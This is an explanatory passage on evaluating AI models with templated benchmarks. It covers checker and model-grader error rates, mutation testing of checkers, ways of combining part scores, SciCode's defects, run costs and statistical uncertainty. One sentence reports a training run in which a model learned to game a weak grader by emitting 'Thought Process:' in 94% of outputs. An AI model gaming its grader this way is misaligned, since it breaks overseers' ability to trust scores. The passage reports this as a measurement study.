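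A person or a model has to read a free-text explanation to grade it. A program can fill in a rubric from the reference solution, as PARAMETR-Bench does, and a model grader can then compare the response with each line. One line for the infusion might be "gives the half-life as 5.5 hours (accept 5.4 to 5.7)". The number in the rubric is as reliable as the reference solution, but the grader's reading of the response may be less so. For example, the response "8 hours, or 5.5 if you include the factor of 0.693" contains the right number without settling on it, so one grader may pass it while another fails it.

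### What the errors do to a score

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, r the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p.

The table shows what happens to three models when either error rate, or both, is 10%.

| True score | False rejections only | False acceptances only | Both |
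|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 86% |
| 80% | 72% | 82% | 74% |
| 20% | 18% | 28% | 26% |

False rejections lower the scores of strong models the most, and false acceptances raise the scores of weak models the most. Both errors shrink the differences between models by a factor of 1 − a − r, where a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate. If both rates are 10%, the factor is 0.8, so a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4. The order of the models stays the same as long as the error rates are the same for all of them.

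A checker can wrongly reject a larger share of one model's correct answers than another's if that model tends to write answers in a form the checker can't parse. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time but usually adds a unit, and the checker rejects 15% of its correct answers. Model B is right 75% of the time, and the checker rejects only 2% of its correct answers. A then scores 68% and B scores 73.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher, and running more instances makes this wrong order look more certain.

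Hugging Face ranks openly available models on a public leaderboard. Its article *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that when the company replaced the checker for mathematics questions, many models rose by 200 places or more, although the models had not changed.

### Audits of rule-based checkers

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, because developers also use these checkers in training, to reward a model for each answer that passes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics collections. GPT-4o labelled the responses as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers passed were correct, but the checkers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest collection.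 They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On a set of general science questions, one of the three checkers rejected 53% of correct answers.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a common checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, to be correct. The team read 200 of those and disagreed with the models on only one. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses. The share of correct responses that the checker rejected is lower, probably around a tenth, because the team had generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and the checker passed most of them. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such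 as an interval in place of an inequality.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Some of the disagreement may be due to Gemini's mistakes. A model grader outperformed the rules by an especially large margin in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and by a smaller margin in economics, which has more multiple-choice questions.

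Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used metamorphic testing to evaluate four checkers without a human or model judge. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the harmless rewrites they are supposed to handle. The last two figures are both for Math-Verify, run with different settings. Hugging Face had adopted Math-Verify to improve its leaderboard.

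With Math-Verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of these failures. For example, Math-Verify accepted one half as a typeset fraction but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it. These percentages show which forms an author should test, but they don't predict how many real answers a checker will reject, because models write some variants more often than others.

Xin also tried forms that not every checker is meant to handle. The table gives the percentage accepted by three of the checkers.

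| Form of the correct answer | Math-Verify, plain setting | Math-Verify, default | Text normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a unit after it | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| In scientific notation | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| After the words "The answer is" | 28.2 | 39.6 | 48.9 |

False acceptances were rarer. The checker that accepted 87.3% of the rewrites has a relative tolerance of 0.01%, so it accepted every whole number that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the right answer was smaller. At 10,000, being off by one is an error of exactly 0.01%. A checker should therefore have a tolerance of zero when the answer is a count.

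Math-Verify is also weak on questions with several answers, according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). Benchmarks with subcomponents can avoid this by having the model return each answer in its own labelled field.

Better rules reduce checker errors but don't eliminate them. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a checker that learns comparison rules from examples and stores them in a form people can edit. It reached 93% accuracy across four benchmarks. Huang and colleagues sent only the rejected answers to a model grader. This recovered about 3% of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers that passed were still right.

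### How reliable are model graders?

Model graders more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some model graders err more often by rejecting correct answers, such as a specialised grader that rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones.

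Some graders pass responses that contain no answer. In another study in the survey, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. An ordinary model is unlikely to answer with only a colon, but a model trained against a weak grader may learn to. In one such training run, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

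*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, which tests how well graders apply rubrics. Each of its 2,458 items pairs a model's output with one yes-or-no criterion. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (pieces of words), and records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every item, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by going back to the evidence. This work took about 500 hours.

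The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the grader marks as satisfied and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it marks as unsatisfied. In the notation above, this is 1 − (r + a)/2, and a grader that guesses at random gets 50%. The table shows some of the 18 graders.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
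| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, before settling disagreements | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best model graders were about as accurate as the people, but a balanced accuracy of 89.4% still means the error rates r and a add up to about 21%. A true difference of 10 points between two models would therefore show up as about 8.

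The graders' two main mistakes were counting partial evidence as full success and adding requirements that were not in the criterion. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini and Claude were more lenient. But on the research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient, and Claude was strict about facts and formatting. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped on the reports and 21% on the coding records. Changing the grader therefore changes which answers lose marks, even if both graders are about equally accurate overall.

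Peng and colleagues also used a fifth of the items to test ways of saving money and improving accuracy. Asking about four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested grader's score on the coding records, often by more than 10 points. A majority vote among several runs of the same grader helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Voting can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. They had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so a less carefully edited rubric would probably give worse results. A rubric filled in from a template should be easier to apply, since it contains exact values and the responses are usually short.

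### Does grading by parts help?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a model grader at RAND, an American research organisation. In the simplest method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Two others split the grading into parts. In "criteria decomposition", a model divides the rubric into its own weighted criteria. In "list of items", the grader checks each item the experts listed and the program adds up the results. The table gives the average error, meaning the distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the grading scale.

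| Task and splitting method | GPT-4.1: whole rubric | GPT-4.1: split | Claude 3.5 Haiku: whole rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, decomposition | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| Responses to harmful requests, decomposition | 9.8 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| Biology questions, list of items | 12.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| Ordering DNA online, list of items | 3.8 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

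Splitting the overall judgement into a list of criteria usually made the grades worse, except in biology, where three smaller models did better with the list. Most of those differences are within the margin of error, because there were only 48 biology responses. A model wrote the criteria, and the team tuned their weights on artificial examples. The results are therefore a good reason not to divide an overall judgement into invented parts, but weaker evidence against using subcomponents whose right answers are known in advance.

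Dev and colleagues also asked three administrative assistants to grade essays. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs, at less than a thousandth of the cost. On the biology questions, three research assistants with little biology training did about as well as GPT-4.1. Both groups were very small.

Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, call a criterion in plain language a "natural language unit test". They trained a grader to estimate the probability P(k) of each score k from 0 to 6 and report the average, Σ k·P(k). If scores of 4 and 5 each have a probability of 0.5, the response gets 4.5. The larger version's scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.72 on one benchmark and 0.68 on another, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for GPT-4o. On the team's own collection of unit tests, the larger version was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% for GPT-4o.

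Splitting an overall judgement into several tests did not improve LMUnit much either. On RewardBench, where the grader picks the better of two responses, it scored 91.6% with a single test and 90.5% with an equal-weight average of eight general ones. Learned weights raised the eight-test score to 93.5%, but the team had learned them on half of the same data. Tests written for each question did worse than the general tests. The benefit to people was clearer, as expert raters agreed with each other more often when they had explicit tests, and developers found more errors.

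karenina's *Factual QA Benchmark*, a tutorial for a benchmark-building tool, gives the model grader a narrower job. The grader reads the response and copies what it finds into named fields, and ordinary code compares those fields with the right answers. karenina calls the set of fields an "answer template", although it has no slots for producing new questions. In one example, the grader has to extract the blood type that the response names as the most common in the world. It never sees that the expected answer is O+, so it can't be influenced by it.

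A checker can also grade several fields in one answer. For "How do mRNA vaccines work?", the delivery mechanism and the protein each count for 40% of the score, and the immune response counts for 20%. The same approach would suit the infusion question. A model would extract four numbers and their units from the text, and code would convert and check them.

The tutorial demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how often it is wrong, and the vaccine example appears to contain a false rejection. The example's instructions list "mRNA instructions", "messenger RNA" and "genetic code" as phrases the grader might extract, but the code accepts only an exact match with "mrna". All three phrases would therefore fail, and a correct response would lose 40% of its marks.

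### Planting faults

Programmers use mutation testing to find out whether their tests would detect a mistake. They make copies of a working program and plant a small fault in each one, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. The tests must also pass on the original program, because a test that always fails would kill every mutant.

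A checker can be tested the same way, with wrong answers in place of faulty programs. For the half-life in the first infusion instance, "5.5 h", "5.545 hours" and "5 h 33 min" should pass. The checker should fail 8.0 hours (which leaves out the factor 0.693), 0.087 hours (which inverts the ratio) and 5.5 minutes (which has the wrong unit). Mistakes that a student might make are more useful than random numbers. EngTrace also used planted defects, and *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a model grader. Its 273 constructed cases included numbers off by one, extra punctuation and blank answers. The grader made three errors, all on blank answers.

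*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used mutation testing to find out whether coding agents can write good tests. For each of 165 command-line applications, the agents received a detailed description, but not the application itself, and had to write a complete set of tests. The researchers then ran these tests on the working application and on an average of 74 mutants of it. In a separate task, the agents wrote the application from the same description.

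| Agent's model | Mutants killed (%) | Tests that pass on the working application (%) | Reference tests passed by the agent's own application (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

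The stronger agents' tests were nearly all valid, but they missed about half or more of the faults. One mutant of a search tool ignored the second of two files, and Sol's tests missed this because they never searched more than one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. It passed Opus's test, which requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands.

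When Sol could experiment with the working application, more of its tests were valid (98.4%), but its mutation score barely changed, at 38.1%. The combined tests of Opus, Sol and Gemini killed 59% of the mutants, while Opus's tests alone killed 54% of the same mutants. The agents' tests reflected what the applications should do but covered too few combinations of inputs.

The scores are low partly because the mutants are hard to catch. Egashira and colleagues selected and refined them so that few reference tests would detect each one, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test out of a typical 679. The reference tests catch every mutant by construction. A coding agent wrote the reference tests too, but it had the original application and its tests to work from. The low scores therefore apply to writing tests from a description alone, which is how a model would usually write a checker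 for a new template.

Testing a model-written checker only on correct answers would not reveal this weakness. Model-written tests can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of model-written tests for software repairs, in which 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Checking one number and its unit is much simpler than testing a whole application, and current models can probably write the code for it. Someone who knows the field should still supply wrong answers to test the checker, such as 50 mg/min for a drip that should run at 50 mg/h.

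## What the parts say about the whole

Once every subcomponent has a working checker, the author has to combine the results into one score. Suppose a model omits the factor ln 2 (0.693) in the first infusion instance and gives the half-life as 8 hours instead of 5.5. It then multiplies that by 3.32, the number of half-lives needed to reach 90% of steady state, and answers 26.6 hours for the last part instead of 18.4. Both doses are right. This response earns between 0% and 75%, depending on the scoring rule.

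### Adding up the marks

| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of parts | Every part counts equally | 50% |
| All parts required | The response passes only if every part passes | 0% |
| Weighted parts | Here, each dose counts 35% and each time 15% | 70% |
| Carried forward | The checker compares the last answer with 3.32 times the model's own half-life | 75% |

An average score doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model that gets half the parts of every question right scores 50%, and so does a model that gets half the questions completely right and the rest completely wrong. If a question counts only when every part is right, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. Weights let the author count a wrong dose, which could hurt a patient, more heavily than a wrong half-life, but the author has to choose the weights by judgement.

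Some benchmarks combine these rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that tests AI models, describes several. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks about long documents, graded on 1,275 criteria in total. Its main score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion, but the company also publishes the average share of criteria met. In the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any "blocking" check gets zero, and the other attempts get a weighted score. An infusion benchmark could treat any dose ten times too high as a blocking failure.

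Carried-forward scoring recalculates the expected answer from the model's earlier value, much as a teacher does when marking an exam by hand, so the author has to write the reference solution in separate steps. The checker should accept both 26.6 and 18.4 hours for the last part, because a model with the wrong half-life can still get the correct answer, 18.4, by calculating it directly from the volume and clearance. Authors may also want to withhold credit if the earlier mistake makes the next step easier.

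### Inherited errors and missing skills

Under strict scoring, the model loses two marks for forgetting ln 2. It handled the logarithm in the last part correctly, but the two failures together suggest that it can do neither calculation.

An evaluator can tell an inherited error from a missing skill by asking the last part alone and supplying its input: "The half-life is 5.5 hours. How long does the drug take to reach 90% of steady state?" If the model answers about 18.3 hours, it has the skill and its earlier failure was inherited, but if it still fails, it lacks something needed for this step. The test is slightly easier than the original question because the new wording also reveals that the half-life is the quantity to use.

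In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested models on 70 unpublished physics problems, both whole and in parts. Physicists had divided each problem into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 187. In one setup, the model worked through the checkpoints using its own earlier answers. In the other, it received the correct answer to each checkpoint before starting the next. GPT-5 without tools got 15.3% of the checkpoints right in the first setup and 20.0% in the second. It got 5.7% of the whole problems right when it had to solve them without checkpoints.

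Supplying correct answers therefore raised scores by less than 5 points, and GPT-5 still failed 80% of the checkpoints, so most of its failures did not come from earlier errors. The correct answers may also have served as hints, in which case earlier errors mattered even less. These scores are now out of date. When a revised version of the benchmark came out in 2026, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis.

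The comparison can locate a weakness, as in one published problem about detecting errors in a quantum computer. GPT-5 without tools got the first two checkpoints right in all five runs but never got the third right, even when given the correct earlier answers. When it could run code, it got the third right in all five runs with its own earlier answers and in four out of five with the supplied ones. The third answer is a ratio of two long polynomials, so GPT-5 probably understood the problem but could not do the calculation reliably without running code.

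### The arithmetic of composition

If a task has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would therefore complete only about 66% of eight-step tasks (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). To complete 95% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.4% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose each of the eight parts fails in 5% of runs. If no two failures ever occur in the same run, the whole succeeds 60% of the time. If all the failures occur in the same runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. Independent failures would give 66%, which is close to the bottom of this range, so a model whose failures cluster, perhaps because it doesn't know one topic, can succeed much more often.

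These limits apply only when solving the whole problem means passing every part in the same run. A model can do far worse when the whole problem is asked as a single question, because it has to find the steps itself and keep track of the results. It can also do better, for example by using a method that avoids its weak step, or by noticing an impossible result and going back. Part scores from questions that supply correct inputs leave out errors carried over from earlier steps, so they make the whole look easier than it is.

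### SciCode before and after its repair

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 research programming problems divided into 338 parts. The model writes code for each part, and a problem counts as solved only if every part and the combined program are correct. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the parts but only 3 of the 65 test problems (4.6%). GPT-4o solved 25.0% of the parts and one problem. SciCode's *Leaderboard* later listed o1-preview with 28.5% of the parts and 7.7% of the problems. Because the models solved so few problems, these scores are weak evidence about whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole.

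By July 2026, the best models solved about 60% of the parts in SciCode, and progress seemed to have stopped. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor. The share of parts solved is the only SciCode score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, republishes from Artificial Analysis.

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, found that the benchmark was mostly to blame. Their audit of the 65 test problems found 263 defects, 192 of which could cause the checker to reject a correct answer. For example, one checker accepted only the results of a particular sequence of random numbers. The team dropped one problem that had no unique answer. In the other 64, the 192 defects affected 54% of the parts but 91% of the problems, and a single false rejection fails the whole problem when all parts are required.

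They also used the corrected checkers to regrade programs that models had written for the original benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview went from 130 correct parts to 160, and from 6 solved problems to 19. The programs were unchanged, so the increase came entirely from the grading.

The team then ran twelve models on the corrected questions. Scores on the parts rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and scores on whole problems rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. The table shows six of the models. The last column is the share of problems a model would solve if its failures were independent and every problem had the average number of parts, about 4.5.

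| Model | Parts failed (of 287) | Problems failed (of 64) | Problems solved | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 8 | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 6 | 91% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 14 | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 12 | 81% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 19 | 70% | 47% |

Real problems vary in length, which would raise the expected figures somewhat, but the last four models still did better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures clustered in the same problems. GPT-5.5 failed more parts than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved more problems, because Gemini's eight failures were in eight different problems. These totals do not show whether a cluster came from an error carried over from an earlier part or from a topic the model didn't know.

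Across all twelve models, the correlation between the part score and the whole-problem score is 0.63 on the original benchmark and 0.93 on the corrected one. Once the checkers worked, a model's score on the parts was therefore a good guide to its score on whole problems. Most of the scores come from single runs, so small differences, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, may disappear if the runs are repeated. Only the team itself reviewed the corrections.

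The models in the table received background notes written by experts. Without the notes, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 97.2% to 80.5% on the parts and from 87.5% to 51.6% on whole problems. Hu, Deng and colleagues looked at 31 parts that at least two of three models failed without the notes and passed with them. They found errors that a developer could act on. In one problem, the question specified an unusual form of an equation, but all three models used the textbook form until the notes repeated the instruction. In another, the models got a physical quantity wrong by a factor of two.

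### Chemistry questions in bundles

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, designed a score that rewards finishing a series of linked questions. Their benchmark has 203 questions in 50 bundles, mostly about organic chemistry. A model's scope score is its share of the 262 available points. In 23 of the bundles, the questions build on one another and get harder, and for each of these a model also earns

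depth = 2S sin³(πω/2),

where S is the number of points the model earned in the bundle and ω is the proportion of the bundle it completed. Finishing half of a bundle earns 18% of the maximum depth, and finishing three quarters earns 59%. The rule falls between an average and a requirement to get everything right.

Gemini 3 Pro did best of the ten models, with 27.8% for scope and 10.7% for depth. The team's "human experts", who were chemistry majors at top universities, scored 36.3% for scope. The depth scores look too low because the team divides them by 524, twice the points in all 50 bundles, although only 23 bundles can earn depth. Even a perfect model could not reach 100%. Depth also added little information about these models, since its correlation with scope is 0.98. Some correlation is inevitable because both scores come from the same answers.

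Linked questions are vulnerable to the same kind of defect as SciCode's. In one of the paper's example bundles, the model has to predict the products of two reactions and explain why a small change in the starting material makes them different. The paper prints both reactions with the same starting material, which contains a three-atom ring, but the answer to the second is based on a four-atom ring. A model that works from the printed question will get the second product wrong. If the three questions count equally and it answers the other two correctly, it gets only 43% of the maximum depth. The explanation would also be hard to get right, because the printed starting materials are identical.

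A separate set of 50 single-step questions tests elementary skills, such as writing a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents its structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The table compares these questions with related categories in the main benchmark. The ranges cover all ten models, but 76% is an approximate average for models without step-by-step reasoning and 90% is an approximate average for models with it.

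| Skill | Single-step questions | Related category in the main benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linking structures to properties | 76–90% | 29–45% |
| Writing structures in SMILES | 29–57% | 0.3–20% |

Models that did well on the elementary questions did not do as well on the harder ones. Even those that answered about 90% of the property questions correctly got less than half of the points for reasoning about properties in the main benchmark. The elementary results did show which skill was weaker, since the models did worse at writing structures than at reasoning about properties in both sets.

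Hu, Zou and colleagues conclude that SMILES is the main bottleneck, and report that differences in SMILES performance account for about 82% of the variance in the overall score. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because SMILES answers make up much of the overall score. The results from the separate elementary set are more convincing evidence.

### The same total from different mistakes

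*PRL-Bench* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks, each with several subtasks. Every subtask has a final answer and a rubric for the intermediate steps. GPT-5 awards points for both, and the team converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 44.27.

GPT-5.4 scored 37.38 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.40, but they made different kinds of errors. About 47% of GPT-5.4's errors were wrong concepts or formulas, while 64% of Claude's were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after repeated attempts to derive the same result. A developer would presumably try to fix these problems differently, for example by teaching GPT-5.4 more physics and training Claude to plan long tasks.

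Zhang and colleagues kept the subtasks fairly independent so that a mistake in one would not spoil the others. This makes each subtask better evidence of a particular skill, but it removes some of the difficulty of real research, where a later step often depends on an earlier one. Their main results don't include the share of tasks in which a model got every subtask right, so readers cannot tell from them whether success on the parts predicted success on the whole.

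### Passing the parts and doing the job

A system can fail even though every piece passes its unit tests. One function may return a drip rate in mg/h while the next treats the number as mg/min. Both functions pass their own tests, but the patient gets 60 times the intended dose. Programmers therefore also test the assembled system.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) applies this objection to benchmarks made of isolated subtasks. It consists of 56 complete research projects that 42 physicists based on their own work. An AI agent must read the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write a paper. It passes only if it meets every test and every blocking criterion. None of the 26 configurations passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. A manual review found that the best agents' main weaknesses were a lack of rigour and expert intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and errors of execution,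 which single-step questions are good at detecting, mattered less. The abstract gives no scores for parts of projects, so the low pass rate alone does not show how misleading such scores would have been.

The usual reply is that unit tests are meant to help a developer find out what to fix. The results support that use better than they support predicting performance on whole problems. The 0.93 correlation on the corrected SciCode is high partly because a whole problem there consists entirely of its parts. On CritPt, where the whole was a separate question, the checkpoint scores correctly ranked GPT-5 above the other models but gave little indication of how rarely it would solve a full problem. Whether any of these scores predict usefulness in professional work is a separate question.

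Part scores can misdiagnose a model's weaknesses if the checker is faulty. For two years, SciCode's low part scores looked like evidence that models were bad at scientific programming, but more than half of the parts had defects that could reject correct work. Part scores can also mislead when an error in one part carries into later parts, unless evaluators also test the later parts with correct inputs.

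A benchmark's author can learn more from the same runs by reporting both the score for each part and the share of instances with every part right. It also helps to ask a few whole questions without listing the steps, such as the total amount of drug given in the first 24 hours of the infusion. If a model gets both doses right but the total wrong, it failed to combine them correctly.

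## What a run costs and how far the score can be trusted

A benchmark built from templates costs much more to write than to run. An expert has to write each template, and someone else has to validate it, for example by solving a few instances independently and giving the checkers some wrong answers. This work is paid for once, but every model tested adds the cost of running the suite. That cost depends on the number of instances, the answer length, the number of repeats and the grading method.

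### A budget for 25 templates

A suite with 25 templates like the infusion question, and 20 instances of each, would have 500 questions per run. If each template takes one expert eight hours to write and another expert four hours to validate, at $100 an hour, building the suite would cost $30,000. The hours and rate are guesses, and a simple template could take much less time.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices as Astra's. If each question is 300 tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, one run costs about $41, nearly all of it for output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists discounted rates at half the standard price.

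The table adds the cost of grading. It assumes that an expert spends two minutes on each four-part response, and that a model grader reads 1,200 tokens and writes 300.

| Cost | One run of one model | Five runs of each of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, at Astra's price | $41 | $2,060 |
| Grading by a program | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Grading by GPT-6.2 Sol | $3 | $135 |
| Grading by an expert | $1,667 | $83,333 |

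After 18 runs, expert grading would have cost as much as building the suite. Grading with a program is only slightly cheaper than grading with a model, so the main reason to use a program is consistency. A model grader may score one system more leniently than another, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that only using more graders reduces this error, while asking more questions does not. Human raters also differ in severity. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, these differences accounted for 27–33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings of the benchmark's items.

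### Why two runs differ

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

In practice the runs can still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a company's servers process several customers' requests in one batch, and that the batch's size can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one ranks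 higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this instability at different batch sizes. Switching from one 16-bit number format (BF16) to a more precise one (FP16) reduced the variation in the top token's probability by a factor of about 5 to 11. Changing a single word, such as "the" to "that", often doesn't affect the grade.

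Setting the temperature to zero can also make the score a worse estimate of ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, the model always passes a question it had a 60% chance of getting right and always fails one where it had a 40% chance. Repeated runs then give the same score, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

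The model may change without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 36 likely changes across six of the ten companies, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could alter a benchmark score.

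The benchmark's author can also introduce differences by drawing instances with a new seed or correcting a checker. The design makes both avoidable, because saved instances keep the questions the same and saved answers can go through the new checker without another call to the model, as in the regrading of SciCode. Differences can still come from randomness in the model's answers, hardware, batching or silent updates to the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can rule out silent updates and control most of the hardware effects.

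### The three sources of error

The spread between repeated runs is only part of the uncertainty in a score. Write the result of one run of one instance as

X = μ + a + b + e,

where μ is the model's average accuracy over all the templates an author might have written. The term a is the amount by which this template is easier or harder than average, b is the same for this instance within its template, and e is the luck of this run. Let their variances be A, B and E. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. With T templates, I instances of each and R runs of each instance, the suite contains T independent values of a, T × I of b and T × I × R of e. The variance of the score is therefore

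A/T + B/(TI) + E/(TIR),

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and μ.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 70%. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 0.06 of this comes from differences between templates, a typical template is about 24 percentage points easier or harder than average (√0.06 ≈ 0.24). The remaining 0.15 comes from instances and runs. The table shows the standard error for one run.

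| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treating 500 questions as independent: √(0.21/500) | 2.0 points |
| 25 templates of 20 instances: √(0.06/25 + 0.15/500) | 5.2 points |
| 50 templates of 10 instances: √(0.06/50 + 0.15/500) | 3.9 points |
| 25 templates of 20, if only these templates matter: √(0.15/500) | 1.7 points |

A 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side, so the score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 60 to 80%. The first calculation in the table would give 66 to 74%. Generating more instances from the same 25 templates hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number the standard error would be 4.9 points. These figures exclude checker errors, which don't average out with more questions.

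Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when their questions come in groups. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that asks each of 250 problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

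Subcomponents add another layer of grouping. The infusion question has four graded parts, so 500 instances give 2,000 results, but these are not independent because one misunderstanding can affect several parts of the same instance. The simplest remedy is to average the parts of each instance first, then apply the formula to those averages.

### Repeats or fresh instances?

Suppose that 0.09 of the remaining variance comes from instances and 0.06 from runs, and that the budget allows 2,500 answers. Running the same 500 questions five times lowers the standard error from 5.2 to 5.1 points, while running 100 instances of each template once lowers it to 5.0. The difference is larger if the score only has to describe these 25 templates. The standard error is then 1.4 points with repeats and 0.8 with fresh instances. Fresh instances do better because they average out both kinds of variation, and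 they cost no more to run than repeats.

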